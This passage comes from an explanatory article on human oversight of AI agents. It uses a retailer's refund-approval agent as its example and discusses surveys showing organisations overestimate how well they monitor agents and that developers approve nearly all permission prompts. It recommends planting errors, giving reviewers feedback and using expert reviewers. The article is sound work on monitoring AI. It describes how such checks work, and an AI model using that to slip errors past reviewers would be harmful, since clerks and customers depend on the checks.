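Respondents described their own organisations, and nobody checked their answers against logs. The article's commentary comes from a vice-president at Illumio, which sells software for limiting what systems can reach and so benefits if readers are worried. Readers would need to know who paid for the survey and how it recruited respondents before treating 70% as typical of organisations in general. The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative than either figure alone, because the same people gave both answers. It suggests that organisations overestimate how well they can watch their agents.

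Developers can look more sceptical, depending on what they are asked to approve. V and colleagues cite a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users initially accepted few of their AI tools' suggestions. Yet Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. A developer who rejects one piece of code may still approve the command that runs the next piece, so trust in one part of an agent's work doesn't reliably predict trust in another.

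### Practices the evidence supports

The retailer should measure both overtrust and undertrust. It can detect overtrust by continuing to plant errors in the approval queue. One planted error each working day would take the clerks about nine hours a year. It can detect undertrust by having an experienced clerk reread 100 rejected proposals, which would take a little over three hours. Clerks can also record their own decision before seeing the agent's on about one case in 20, which shows whether the agent is correcting them or misleading them.

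Clerks also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The warehouse's inspections, later complaints and the fortnightly audits show some of these outcomes, and the retailer can send them to whoever approved the refund. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results halfway through and then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but Jones and colleagues' randomised comparison also favours feedback. The retailer should show errors alongside the number of correct proposals, so that one bad refund doesn't put clerks off a reliable agent. It should also break the results down by type of claim.

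Reviewers should know the work and have time for it. A clerk who has settled hundreds of damage claims is probably a better reviewer than one who has used the agent a lot. If the retailer sets a target of two minutes per case, it should let clerks exceed it on disputed claims without penalty.

Explanations can still save time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that sets out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The retailer can try a screen like this, but should keep planting errors after introducing it, because the clerks will probably say they like it whether or not they catch more errors.
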